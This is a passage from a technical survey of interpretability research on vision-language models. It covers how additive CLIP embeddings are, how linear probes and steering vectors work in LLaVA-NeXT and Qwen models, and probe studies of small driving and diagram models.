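
Both arrangements are additive. In the rectangle, the widest-margin boundary between blue and red is the line x = 1, whichever combination is missing from training. In the slanted arrangement, training without the red car puts the boundary at x = 3, halfway between the two buses, so the classifier labels the red car, at x = 2, as blue. A classifier trained on all four slanted points would label them all correctly.

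Conversely, in the same two-valued setting, additive embeddings with orthogonal concept directions guarantee transfer and stability. Each concept has 2^(k−1) pairs of twins, so any subset of more than 2^(k−1) combinations contains at least one complete pair, and one pair is enough to determine the boundary.

Stability is the theorem's most demanding assumption, and Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealization. They give examples without stability in which linear classifiers label every combination perfectly but the additive approximation fits poorly, with an R² as low as 0.32. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the classifiers, which are widest-margin boundaries. CLIP's encoder, however, was itself trained on one particular dataset, and its classifiers are usually caption embeddings.

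Uselis and colleagues present the result as a basis for the linear representation hypothesis, which would then follow necessarily from compositional generalization. This claim is too strong for existing models, because the theorem applies only to models that generalize perfectly from every permitted subset, and none of the models they test does. A model that lacks the structure must break one of the requirements somewhere, but the theorem does not determine how often it will err, or how additive a model with, say, 90 per cent accuracy should be.

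### How many dimensions the structure needs

Divisibility requires at least as many dimensions as concepts (d ≥ k). When each concept has two values, each classifier cuts the space once, and the k cuts must produce 2^k regions, one for each combination of values. In a plane, three cuts produce at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. There are likewise too few regions whenever d < k.

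The number of values per concept does not enter into this bound, because a concept can place all its values along one line. If value j sits at position j, a classifier that gives it the score 2jx − j² picks the value nearest to x, even in the middle of the line. Extra dimensions become necessary if the scores must also be uniform, with one fixed score for every match and another for every mismatch. The bound is then

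d ≥ 1 + k(n − 1).

Ten concepts with a hundred values each need only 10 dimensions for correct classification but 991 for uniform scores. The larger of the two OpenAI CLIP models that Uselis and colleagues tested has 768 dimensions. For k concepts with n values each, uniform scores need 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. Trager and colleagues had found that embeddings with an exact linear factorization never span more than this number.

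The bound d ≥ k is compatible with superposition because it applies when every combination of the k concepts must be readable, including those with all k present. Superposition relies on most concepts being absent most of the time.

### How additive pretrained embeddings are

To measure linear factorization, Uselis and colleagues used three image collections that contain every combination of their listed properties. PUG-Animal has rendered animals in 64 settings, dSprites has simple shapes that vary in colour, size, position and orientation, and MPI3D has photographs of real objects. The models included CLIP, SigLIP and related models, along with DINO, a family of encoders trained on images without captions. They trained linear probes for all the concepts in each model and kept only the part of the embedding space that the probes use. They then rescaled this part so that every direction had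 equal variance, a step called whitening. Finally, they averaged embeddings to get one vector per concept value and measured how much of the variance the sums of these vectors explained.

Whitening guards against inflated R² scores. In one artificial example, the embeddings contain no information about the second of two concepts, yet the ordinary R² is 0.991 because the first concept accounts for nearly all the variance. Whitening lowers the score to 0.564.

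The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so sums of concept vectors capture about half of the relevant variance. An encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every pretrained model scored higher than it on every dataset. As the artificial example suggests, a score near one half could mean that all the concepts are roughly additive, or that some are almost perfectly additive and others hardly at all. The variance that the sums did not capture was spread over many directions, with no dominant pattern.

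Vectors for different concepts are also only approximately at right angles. Their average absolute cosine was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder. Exact right angles would give zero, and two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. Vectors for different values of the same concept were much more alike, at 0.53 to 0.55. In one CLIP-type model, the vectors for size in dSprites lay almost along a line, while those for orientation traced a smooth curve in two dimensions. A linear factorization permits such curves because it requires only a fixed vector for each value of a concept, so a concept with more than two values need not have a single direction.

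Uselis and colleagues then tested whether the more additive models generalize better. They trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on another, unseen 10 per cent. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² tended to be more accurate, and the random encoder scored lowest on both measures. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, although it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. It also appeared when they used captions instead of trained probes, both on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a collection of unusual pairings of adjectives and nouns.

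This correlation fits the theorem but is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The models differ in size and training data, and either could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other. The two measures also both depend on the probes, which determine the accuracy and the part of the space used to compute the R².

### Varying the training data

Experiments that control the training data can separate some of these influences. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), the same group trained image networks from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. If each property has n values, there are n² combinations, and the network sees each value with only some of the n values of the other property. The group could separately vary the number of pictures, the number of values and the share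 of combinations seen.

Adding more pictures of the same combinations barely improved accuracy on unseen ones. When each property had three values and each value appeared with only one value of the other property, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent below accuracy on seen ones after a fourfold increase in data. The network had little chance of succeeding in that test, because if red things are always round, more red circles cannot teach it which of the two properties is called colour. A check on the MPI3D photographs provides stronger evidence, because each value there appeared with two values of the other property and extra pictures still brought no benefit.

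Accuracy on unseen combinations rose with more partners per value. It also rose with more values per property, even when the number of partners stayed the same and the share of combinations seen therefore fell. On coloured handwritten digits, with 60,000 training pictures throughout, increasing the share of combinations seen from 40 to 80 per cent raised one model's accuracy on the unseen ones from 66.0 to 95.1 per cent and a vision transformer's from 71.0 to 94.5 per cent. On a set of irregular shapes, by contrast, doubling a transformer's training pictures from 60,000 to 120,000 without adding combinations lowered its accuracy from 66.0 to 57.3 per cent.

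The geometry changed along with the accuracy. Uselis and colleagues tested what information the trained networks held by fitting linear probes on examples of all the combinations, including those left out of the networks' training.

| Share of combinations seen | Accuracy of these probes | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Little |
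| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Emerging |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

Both properties became linearly readable well before their representations became additive. In the middle range, a probe could recover both properties perfectly, but a classifier could not yet generalize to new combinations. The R² here was computed without whitening, so the 0.8 is not directly comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 of the pretrained models.

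Since only the data changed, diversity must have caused both the additive structure and the better accuracy. The experiments do not establish that the structure caused the accuracy, but a proof in the same paper makes this plausible. If the embeddings are exactly additive and the value vectors are independent enough, two partners per value suffice for perfect generalization. With ten digits and ten colours, 20 combinations would determine the other 80, by sums such as

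u(red 3) = u(red 7) + u(blue 3) − u(blue 7).

The independence condition rules out some properties, such as size in dSprites if the vectors for its values all lie along one line.

This recipe worked only partly on pretrained models. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property, but no model was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Training the probes on more combinations did not close the gap. On the irregular shapes, after training on 93 per cent of the combinations, a linear probe reached 76 per cent on CLIP and 86 per cent on a large DINO model. A small non-linear network reached 84 and 95 per cent, so some of the information that transfers to new combinations is not encoded linearly.

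Web data may be part of the reason. Most of the adjective-noun pairings in the sample that Uselis and colleagues examined never occur in the 400-million-image version of LAION. A larger dataset of the same kind would add many more images of common pairings, such as red cars, but perhaps few of rare ones, such as melted apples.

### Scenes with two objects

The pictures discussed so far each had one value for each concept. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined scenes with two objects, where a model must also register which colour belongs to which shape. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging over the scenes that contain it. In one set of rendered scenes, sums of two object vectors explained 75 to 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 47 to 53 per cent for a random encoder.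 When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, a probe classified the resulting embedding as the edited scene in at least 94 per cent of cases.

At the level of objects, then, CLIP's embeddings are largely additive. They cannot be exactly additive all the way down to colours and shapes, because the sum

u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere

is the same for a red cube with a blue sphere as for a blue cube with a red sphere. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings can tell such scenes apart, and so can probes on its text embeddings, which means that the object vectors contain something beyond the sum of their concepts. Yet CLIP is poor at matching the right caption to the right scene. Uselis and colleagues trace this to the extra component, which a simple neural network could not predict from the colour and shape. It seems to differ from one combination to the next, so the image encoder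 and the text encoder have no common rule that would make them agree on a new object.

Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial scenes learned to match captions to new objects once their training data included enough combinations, so the failure is not inherent in this kind of model. They did this by multiplying the contributions of colour and shape instead of only adding them. This is consistent with the necessity theorem, which assumes that each picture has a single colour and a single shape, but it limits what additivity can explain. A scene's embedding may be linear in "red cube" and "blue sphere" without being linear in "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere".

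## ImageNet classes inside LLaVA-NeXT

CLIP's image encoder also supplies the visual input of LLaVA-NeXT. Because this VLM generates text, steering can test whether a concept direction in its activations affects what it writes. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used both probes and steering on the 7-billion-parameter version, in which a two-layer projector connects the encoder to Vicuna, a 32-layer language model. Vicuna was trained only on text before it was fine-tuned on images, and Rajaram and colleagues wanted to know whether the visual concepts reuse directions it already had for words.

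### Reading the class of a picture

Their concepts were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where every picture has one label, such as "pizza" or "backpack". At a chosen layer they averaged the residual stream over all N image positions and trained a single linear layer on the result:

h̄ = (1/N) Σ h_i, scores = W h̄ + b.

Each row of W is the probe's direction for one class, and the class with the highest of the 1,000 scores is the prediction. The average discards the layout of the picture and gives small objects little weight, so a lemon that covers 5 of 500 positions contributes one per cent of h̄.

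Probes throughout the language model were about as accurate as classifiers trained directly on the features of dedicated image encoders. These encoders included DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and ResNet-152, an older network trained on labelled pictures.

Much of this accuracy probably comes from the encoder, since CLIP's features already separate the classes well. The residual stream keeps its input until a layer writes a vector that cancels it, so the class could remain readable in a late layer even if no layer had used it. Rajaram and colleagues went on to test steering because a probe often finds a direction that has no effect on the output.

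### From hay bales to a picnic

The researchers drew random pairs of classes, a source and a target, and computed v as the mean h̄ of the target pictures minus the mean h̄ of the source pictures. The main text reports 50 pairs, but an appendix reports 200. They then showed the model a source picture, added αv at every image position in the layer where they had computed v, and asked nine questions, including what the picture shows, where one would find such a thing and how large it usually is. Three of the questions named one or both classes, which may have made it easier to move the answer towards the target.

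GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer for coherence and for steering, meaning how far the answer had moved towards the target class. Both scores are necessary because a very large α can turn the answer into nonsense, while α = 0 leaves a coherent description of the wrong class. To check the coherence scores, human raters chose the more coherent of two answers to the same question. To check the steering scores, they picked the class that best fitted an answer from four options (the target, the source and two distractors). Their choices correlated strongly with the model's scores.

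The vectors changed the answers in the expected direction. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. When they steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", it described two people in lion costumes at medium strength and two people wearing backpacks at high strength. In these cases the vector seems to replace the object and leave other properties in place, as an additive code would allow. The effect is not reliable, though. When they steered a picture of a pot on a stove towards "groom", the model described a man in a suit at a podium and did not mention the kitchen. These are selected examples, and the study does not measure how often the context is preserved.

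A difference of means also captures more than the class. Pictures of pizza tend to include plates and tables, so v moves the activations towards those of typical pizza pictures, not towards "pizza" alone. This is evidence that the direction matters, but it does not isolate "pizza" from what usually appears with it.

To see what the vectors contained, Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text activations from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, each with a dictionary of about 32,000 directions. They then looked for a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions that pointed the same way as a steering vector. Sums of only 20 directions steered the model about as well as the original vectors. Directions with positive weights were active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights on pictures of the source class. An even split would give about ten directions per class,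 so an ImageNet class seems to correspond to several visual features rather than a single dictionary direction. One SAE feature, for example, responded to crusts and baked goods.

When a picture's pixels were altered slightly to make the model name a different class, the activations shifted along hundreds of SAE directions with no evident connection to either class. These attacks often failed when the question changed, so they are imperfect evidence, but they indicate that the output can also change in ways the class directions do not describe.

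### Readable after the model has finished with it

Steering worked best in early to middle layers and weakened with depth. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the later layers no longer use the image positions, and tested this by setting the activations at all image positions to zero at one layer. Doing this in early layers ruined the answers. The damage fell steeply around the middle of the network, and after layer 12 the answers lost almost no coherence. They infer that by then attention has copied the relevant information from the image positions to the text positions. The model can still use the image for each new word, but only through the earlier layers.

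A probe on the image positions of a late layer can therefore read the image's class even though the model's answer hardly depends on those activations any more. High accuracy there indicates that the residual stream still contains class information, but it is poor evidence of how the model arrives at its answer.

The handover probably happens later than layer 12, however, because a fluent description of a dog gets full marks for coherence even if the picture shows a pizza. Research on making VLMs faster measures accuracy after deleting image positions partway through the network. In *VisiPruner* (2025), deleting them from layer 26 onward lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, only from 61.95 to 61.91 per cent. *HiDrop* (2026) reports almost no loss from removing them after layer 24, but a catastrophic loss from removing them in shallow or middle layers.

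How long a model needs its image tokens also depends on the length of the answer. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all image positions after a chosen layer in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. Early removal did fairly little harm to single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Captions came close to those of the intact model only when the image positions remained until late layers. LLaVA-NeXT's answers of up to 200 tokens are more like captions, so some of their content may well depend on image activations beyond layer 12. The claim that a probe can still read information the model no longer uses is therefore safest for roughly the last quarter of the layers.

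Ghosh and colleagues also replaced image activations at a later layer with those from an early one. The captions kept almost the same meaning however far apart the two layers were, whereas the same swap for text activations did more damage as the distance grew. If later layers do so little to image activations, that would explain why a class probe works at almost any depth.

### Directions taken from words

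The language model inside LLaVA-NeXT must have some representation of the word "pizza". If pictures and words share a code, a direction taken from words should also steer pictures. Rajaram and colleagues tried two recipes:

- The first, based on a technique called the logit lens, subtracts the output vectors that the model uses to score the two class names as next words.
- The second passes the class names through the language model as text and subtracts their activations at the layer in question.

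Neither steered better than random vectors, and the vectors computed from pictures did far better than both.

Their explanation is that few features respond to both images and text in the early layers, where the model still depends on the image positions, and that changing those positions has little effect by the layers where shared features are common. Human raters looked at what activated a sample of about 250 SAE features and individual neurons from the five layers, and described the pictures and the text separately. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched, and such features became more common with depth. This count may understate sharing in the early layers, because an ordinary SAE can split a shared concept by modality, as it did on artificial embeddings in the work on CLIP.

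Results from other models are less negative. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took an SAE direction for "red" from Gemma 2, a text-only model, and added it at the image positions of PaliGemma2, a VLM built on Gemma 2. PaliGemma2's answer for the color of a plain yellow-orange picture changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red as they increased the strength.

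Gan and colleagues also computed vectors for broad concepts. For counting, for example, they subtracted the average activation of other words from the average activation of number-related words. Adding these mean-difference vectors at image positions alone changed accuracy on spatial and counting questions by between −0.7 and +3.3 points in three models, or at most five of the 150 test questions per task. The one much larger gain was on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes, where the counting vector raised the accuracy of the VLM Idefics3 from 60 to 94 per cent. But they chose for each test set whether to add the vector at image positions, text positions or both, so the gain may not have come from a better representation of the image.

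The colour experiment shows that text directions can steer images in at least some cases. This does not contradict the LLaVA-NeXT result, which concerned pairs of object classes in another model and used directions from bare class names.

### Translating the word vectors first

A more recent method suggests why the logit-lens recipe failed. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, note that a VLM's language model already converts visual activations into words whenever it answers a question. They approximate that conversion with a linear map. Fix a question π, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", and let v̄ be the average of the visual vectors that cover the object as they enter the language model. The final vector h, from which the model scores possible next words, is then approximately

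h ≈ b + J_π (v̄ − v̄₀),

where v̄₀ is the average of v̄ over a few sample pictures and b is the average of h. The matrix J_π is the Jacobian, which records how much each entry of h changes when an entry of v̄ changes slightly, again averaged over the sample. If w_red and w_blue are the output vectors for the two words, the visual direction that raises "red" over "blue" fastest is

J_πᵀ (w_red − w_blue).

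The logit lens uses w_red − w_blue without translating it, which assumes that J_π leaves directions unchanged. For example, suppose w_red − w_blue = (1,0) and J_π turns a visual change (x, y) into an output change (2y, x). Adding (1,0) to the visual vector changes the output by (0,1), which is at right angles to (1,0), so the odds of "red" against "blue" stay the same. Adding the translated direction, (0,2), changes the output by (4,0) and raises the score of "red" relative to "blue" by 4.

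De Senneville and colleagues compared several kinds of direction in Qwen3-VL-4B, a generative VLM, using photographs of objects with labelled attributes. In the table, "read" is the percentage of objects for which the direction identified the correct concept out of four. "Steer" is the percentage for which the model's answer became the target concept after they added a vector of the same length as v̄. All methods used 16 pictures per concept except the word embeddings, which need none.

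| Source of the direction | Colour: read | Colour: steer | Object name: read | Object name: steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 49.4 | 19.8 | 84.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained linear probe | 55.0 | 26.0 | 86.8 | 9.7 |
| Word embeddings | 51.7 | 6.8 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 43.8 |

The word embeddings, the model's input vectors for words, work fairly well for reading object names but hardly at all for steering, which resembles the failure in LLaVA-NeXT. They become useful for steering once J_π transforms them, so words and image directions are linked in this model, but by a map that differs a good deal from the identity. Steering towards colours also succeeded in 70 to 77 per cent of cases in four other VLMs. This explanation remains a plausible guess for LLaVA-NeXT, because de Senneville and colleagues did not test that model and steered at the input of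 the language model instead of in its middle layers.

The trained probe is a second case where information can be read from the model but is not much use for steering it. The probe is the best at reading object names, but steering with it changes the model's answer in fewer than one in ten cases.

The translation depends on the question. Maps J_π estimated on the same objects but with different questions differed in accuracy. A map estimated for one type of attribute worked above chance on every other type, but accuracy on activities and object names fell by up to 28 points when the map was estimated for a different type. A single direction for "red" may therefore not work for every question, even where each question has a good linear approximation. The approximation is also loose. For open questions, its top-ranked word matched the model's in only 28 to 38 per cent of cases.

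### When the question comes before the image

In Decoder-as-a-Probe, the question changes only the map from visual vectors to words, not the vectors. Inside the language model, the question can also change the image activations, but only if it comes before the image, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. LLaVA models normally put the image first, so the question cannot affect its activations. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 also accept text before the image, and Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used them to test for this effect in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*.

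One experiment used pictures of three coloured shapes and questions that made some of the shapes relevant, such as "What shapes are above the green square?" A linear probe then predicted from a shape's activations whether the question referred to that shape. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the prompt was empty, described all the shapes but contained no question, or described shapes that were not in the picture. A shape's relevance to the question can therefore be decoded linearly from the activations at the image positions.

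Qwen2.5-VL uses this signal to answer questions. Adding the relevance direction to an irrelevant shape, or subtracting it from a relevant one, changed about 60 per cent of the model's correct answers to counting questions and nearly all of those to yes-or-no and spatial questions. Directions from one task mostly worked on the others, and those from the artificial shapes also worked on 100 photographs.

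Song and colleagues computed concept directions for colours and shapes from pictures without any text. In later layers, a prompt to focus on shape moved the activations further along the direction for the object's shape, and a prompt about colour did the same for its colour. This is compatible with linear representation, because the concept directions can stay fixed while the prompt changes how strongly the activations express them. However, a probe or steering vector calibrated under one prompt may be poorly calibrated for another.

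They then froze the activations of the relevant object from a given layer onwards, so that later layers could not update them. This reduced the model's preference for the correct colour or shape over that of another object in the picture, even when the freeze began in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, by contrast, erasing the image positions after layer 12 had barely affected coherence. These findings are compatible, since a preference may shrink without changing the answer. Late image activations may also matter more when the model reads the question before the picture, so how long a model uses the information a probe can read may depend partly on the order of the prompt.

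### Whole-picture classes in one model

The LLaVA-NeXT results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and Rajaram and colleagues call for tests on other architectures, especially those in which image information enters the language model through separate attention layers instead of the word sequence. The concepts they tested were also coarse. Each picture had one class, and they used the same average over all image positions for both probing and steering. The results therefore do not show whether the model has directions for the number of objects, their positions, or which property belongs to which object.

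Linear methods can do much worse on finer attributes. De Senneville and colleagues list five for which Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes-or-no questions with at least 93 per cent accuracy, while no linear method they tried exceeded 67 per cent. For "laughing", the model reached 95 per cent and the best linear method 66. Averaging could explain this gap more simply than non-linear representation. A laugh occupies only the few positions that cover the face, so averaging over the whole person dilutes its signal, much as averaging over a whole picture would dilute the signal from a lemon.

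## Object presence, count, position and orientation in small driving models

A driving system needs to know simple facts, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, how many there are, where they are and which way they are walking. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested how well linear probes can read such facts at every layer of small generative VLMs. They chose models with fewer than 4 billion parameters because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones. They tested three general-purpose models (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), one model fine-tuned for driving (DriveFusionQA) and two versions of a model trained for spatial reasoning (VST).

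### Pictures that differ in one concept

Pedestrians are common near zebra crossings, so a probe trained on ordinary street photographs could score well on "pedestrian" by detecting the crossing. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided this by using CARLA, a driving simulator, to make counterfactual sets of pictures showing the same street in the same weather with and without a pedestrian. Any crossing is then in both pictures or in neither, so a probe that relied on the background would give both the same label and be right about only one, which is no better than guessing.

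The object stood 5 to 50 metres from the camera, and each distance had its own probes. The test pictures came from a simulated town that did not appear in the training pictures, so memorising streets would not help. The tests were small, with 100 pictures for a two-way concept, so differences of a few points mean little.

Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the patch vectors for each picture because storing them all for thousands of pictures and six models would have taken too much space. In the language model, they also kept the activation at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the shortest distance, averaged over the six models. The encoder probes use the last encoder layer, and the language-model probes use only the last position in the last layer.

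| Concept | Chance | Probe, image encoder | Probe, language model | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 97 | 98 | 94 |
| Traffic barrel present | 50 | 97 | 100 | 91 |
| Number of pedestrians (0–4) | 20 | 68 | 87 | 81 |
| Number of barrels (0–4) | 20 | 82 | 97 | 85 |
| Which blinker of a truck is on | 50 | 55 | 98 | 73 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
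| Pedestrian's walking direction | 50 | 65 | 64 | 50 |
| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 80 | 82 | 46 |

Presence was readable from the middle of the encoder to the end of the language model. Count became more readable in the language model's middle layers, rising for the blinkers from about 55 to 95 per cent within one or two of those layers. The projector usually made little difference, but in InternVL3.5 much of the information about orientation disappeared there.

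The count result may not require a representation of number. If every patch showing a pedestrian has a component along a "pedestrian" direction, three pedestrians add about three times as much to the average as one. A probe could then predict the count from the area that pedestrians cover. This would work at any single distance but not across distances, because a pedestrian at 5 metres covers about four times the area of one at 10 metres. Since each distance had its own probe, the experiment cannot separate number from area.

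### What an average over patches loses

Averaging can also hide a concept completely. Suppose a bicycle covers two patches, and the encoder gives the vector (1,0) to a patch with the front wheel and (0,1) to a patch with the rear wheel.

| Bicycle | Left patch | Right patch | Average | Patches side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing left | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1,0,0,1) |
| Facing right | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0,1,1,0) |

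The averages are identical, so no classifier could use them to tell the two bicycles apart. A linear probe on the separate patches only has to check whether the first number exceeds 0.5. If the encoder instead gave each patch a third number, 1 for a bicycle facing left and 0 for one facing right, the average would preserve it. Theodoridis and colleagues call a concept explicit if it has its own direction within the patches, as in this second case, and implicit if it exists only in the arrangement of the patches.

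To look for implicit concepts, they averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and joined the two averages. On Ovis2.5's encoder, the blinker probe then reached about 92 per cent at 5 metres, where the plain average had been near chance. The pedestrian's side of the road became almost perfectly readable at short distances, and the bicycle's direction became clearly readable in every model except InternVL3.5. The pedestrian's walking direction was only partly readable, in the encoder's middle layers, and had begun to become less readable before the encoder's output.

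The probe on the two halves is still linear, so "implicit" does not mean non-linear here. Averaging within each half would also fail for a bicycle that lies entirely in one half, because the front and rear wheels would share an average. A linear probe on all the patches could handle that case by giving "front wheel" a weight that rises from left to right across the picture and "rear wheel" the opposite weight. The score would then be the front wheel's position minus the rear wheel's, which is negative when the bicycle faces left. A poor result after averaging is therefore weak evidence against a linear representation in the full set of activations.

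Studies that keep more of the patches support this. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), simple linear regressions accurately recovered an object's rotation from the encoder's output, although the information was spread over tens of thousands of features, far more than an averaged vector contains. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports a similar contrast for binding, meaning which properties belong to the same object. In DINOv2, the encoder's single summary vector did poorly, while a probe that learned which patches to weight recovered 92 per cent of the information. That probe had a quadratic readout, so the result shows that the patches contain the information but not that it is encoded linearly. The summary vector and the global average are both standard choices for testing image encoders (*SpaRRTa*, 2026), so this problem probably affects many published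 probe results.

### Objects farther away

In CARLA's 1,920-pixel-wide images, with a 90-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall is about 336 pixels high at 5 metres and 34 at 50 metres, so the area the pedestrian covers shrinks a hundredfold. Probe accuracy fell with distance for every concept, even presence. From 20 metres on, the bicycle's direction was almost unreadable, and the encoder no longer held enough information for the language model to tell which blinker was on. The pedestrian's side of the road remained easier to read. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest this is because a pedestrian is much larger than a blinker and more common in training data.

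The gap between near and far objects first appears in the encoder, which they regard as the main bottleneck at long range. Some of the gap may come from their method, because an object one hundredth the size gets one hundredth of the weight in the average. Accuracy for which side of the road an object is on jumped in the middle of the language model, even at longer distances. The language model can only get this information from the encoder, so the encoder's patches must have contained more of it than a probe on their average could read.

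### Removing a pedestrian by steering

Theodoridis and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer the models' descriptions of a scene. For each model and test set, they took 50 pictures and tried five steering strengths. They counted steering as successful if at least one strength changed the concept as intended and left the rest of the description accurate. Steering succeeded for presence in 94 to 100 per cent of the usable cases. It succeeded for the number of pedestrians in 74 to 98 per cent and for the number of barrels in 43 to 71 per cent, excluding DriveFusionQA, whose descriptions were often too short to judge. Steering did not produce the expected change in orientation.

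These rates are generous, because they count the best of five attempts and lack a comparison with random directions. The results for presence and count are still fairly strong evidence that the models use these directions, since the intervention changed only the image positions in the language model's first layer. Success rates for blinkers and sides of the road were 77 to 100 per cent, but for these the researchers steered a late layer and included the last position. Steering there may replace the word "left" with "right" without changing how the model represents the scene.

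Although a probe could read the pedestrian count well, steering worked on only three of the 38 pictures for which DriveFusionQA gave usable descriptions of the count. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the count and the output, but Theodoridis and colleagues cannot be sure because they did not search the possible steering settings exhaustively.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues divide a model's wrong answers into perceptual failures, where the last layer does not linearly encode the information needed, and cognitive failures, where it does but the model still answers wrongly. They use a linear test because only a linear map lies between the last layer's normalised activation and the scores for the next word. Information that is not linearly readable there can no longer help the model choose the word.

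InternVL3.5 is the clearest case of cognitive failure. It identified the active blinker in 50 per cent of the pictures, which is chance, while a probe on its last layer was right in 99.9 per cent. *RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar gap in a video model asked to count repeated actions.

Theodoridis and colleagues do not give the share of each type of failure, but their accuracies at the shortest distance allow a rough estimate. Averaged over all models and test sets, the models answered about 23 per cent of the questions wrongly, and the language-model probes misclassified about 9 per cent of the pictures. If the probes' errors correspond to the perceptual failures, about 40 per cent of all failures are perceptual and 60 per cent are cognitive. The shares vary widely by concept, with cognitive failures making up an estimated 90 per cent or more of the failures on blinkers but only about 30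 per cent of those on a pedestrian's walking direction. Perceptual failures are presumably more common at longer distances.

"Perceptual" is a slightly misleading name, because the information can also get lost after the encoder. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), probes recovered object locations with 100 per cent accuracy from the image encoders of three models, but less accurately from their language models. By the definition above, such a loss would count as perceptual if it persisted to the last layer, even though a better image encoder would not fix it.

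The cognitive share depends on how the question is asked. Qwen3-VL always named the correct blinker when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", accuracy fell to 52 per cent. Competition between versions of the same word explains at most part of the problem. In some cases, a classifier that used the scores of a few related tokens, such as "tw" for "two", nearly closed the gap between the model and the probe, but in others it made no difference.

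### Nodes and edges in diagrams

*Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) probed one patch at a time instead of averaging. Its images were diagrams of five lettered nodes connected by arrows, and its main model was Qwen3-VL 8B. The probes were trained to predict properties such as the color of node A or the direction of the arrow between A and B.

Some early probes scored 100 per cent through a shortcut. Within each set of test diagrams, node A was always in the same place, so a probe at that place could score perfectly by responding to any colour in the patch, without recognising node A. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added training diagrams without the node or edge in question, for which the correct output was "absent".

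With this correction, the colour and shape of a node became more readable with depth in the encoder, mostly in patches near the node. The numbers of nodes and edges also became readable with depth, but from almost any patch, including blank background. Even in the last encoder layers, accuracy stayed near chance (12.5 per cent for eight colours) for the colour, style, existence and direction of edges, and for whether a two-step path connected A to B.

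In the language model, probe accuracy for most properties of edges rose sharply at the words in the question that name the two nodes, but it improved little for two-step paths. Accuracy for the blinkers in the driving study rose in a similar way. In both cases, probes could easily read a relation between parts of the picture only where the model combined the picture with a question about it.

It is less clear that the encoder lacks linear information about edges. An arrow's direction depends on two nodes and an arrowhead, which usually lie in different patches, so a probe on one patch may miss it, as a probe on an average of patches does. When Yoshida and colleagues repeated the experiment on flowcharts, every property, including those of edges, passed the threshold in the encoder. The threshold is not hard to pass, because a layer's score comes from its best patch, and the best of many patches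 can beat chance by luck. Although the edge properties passed, the model's own answers about arrow direction and paths in flowcharts were right exactly 50 per cent of the time.

To test whether the model uses the readable patches, they replaced the activations there with an average activation and compared the drop in accuracy with that from replacing the same number of random patches. Late in the encoder, replacing the readable patches lowered accuracy by 56 points more than replacing random ones for node shape, and 33 points more for edge colour. This shows that the model relies on those patches, but not that it uses the probe's direction, because the replacement removes everything in the patch, including the letter that identifies the node.

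### Three digits, three fingers, three dots

In the driving pictures, a count always referred to one kind of object. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) asked whether the change from two to three has the same direction in pictures of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They tested 46 image encoders, including those of CLIP and SigLIP.

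Within each kind of picture, they paired images of "two" with images of "three" so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible. For pair k, let Δ_k be the embedding of the "three" minus that of the "two". Their measure of consistency is the average of

cos(Δ_k, mean of the other differences).

The comparison between two kinds of picture used the mean difference from one and the individual differences from the other. The baseline used randomly chosen pairs. The table shows three of the encoders. The supervised transformer learned from labelled pictures, without captions.

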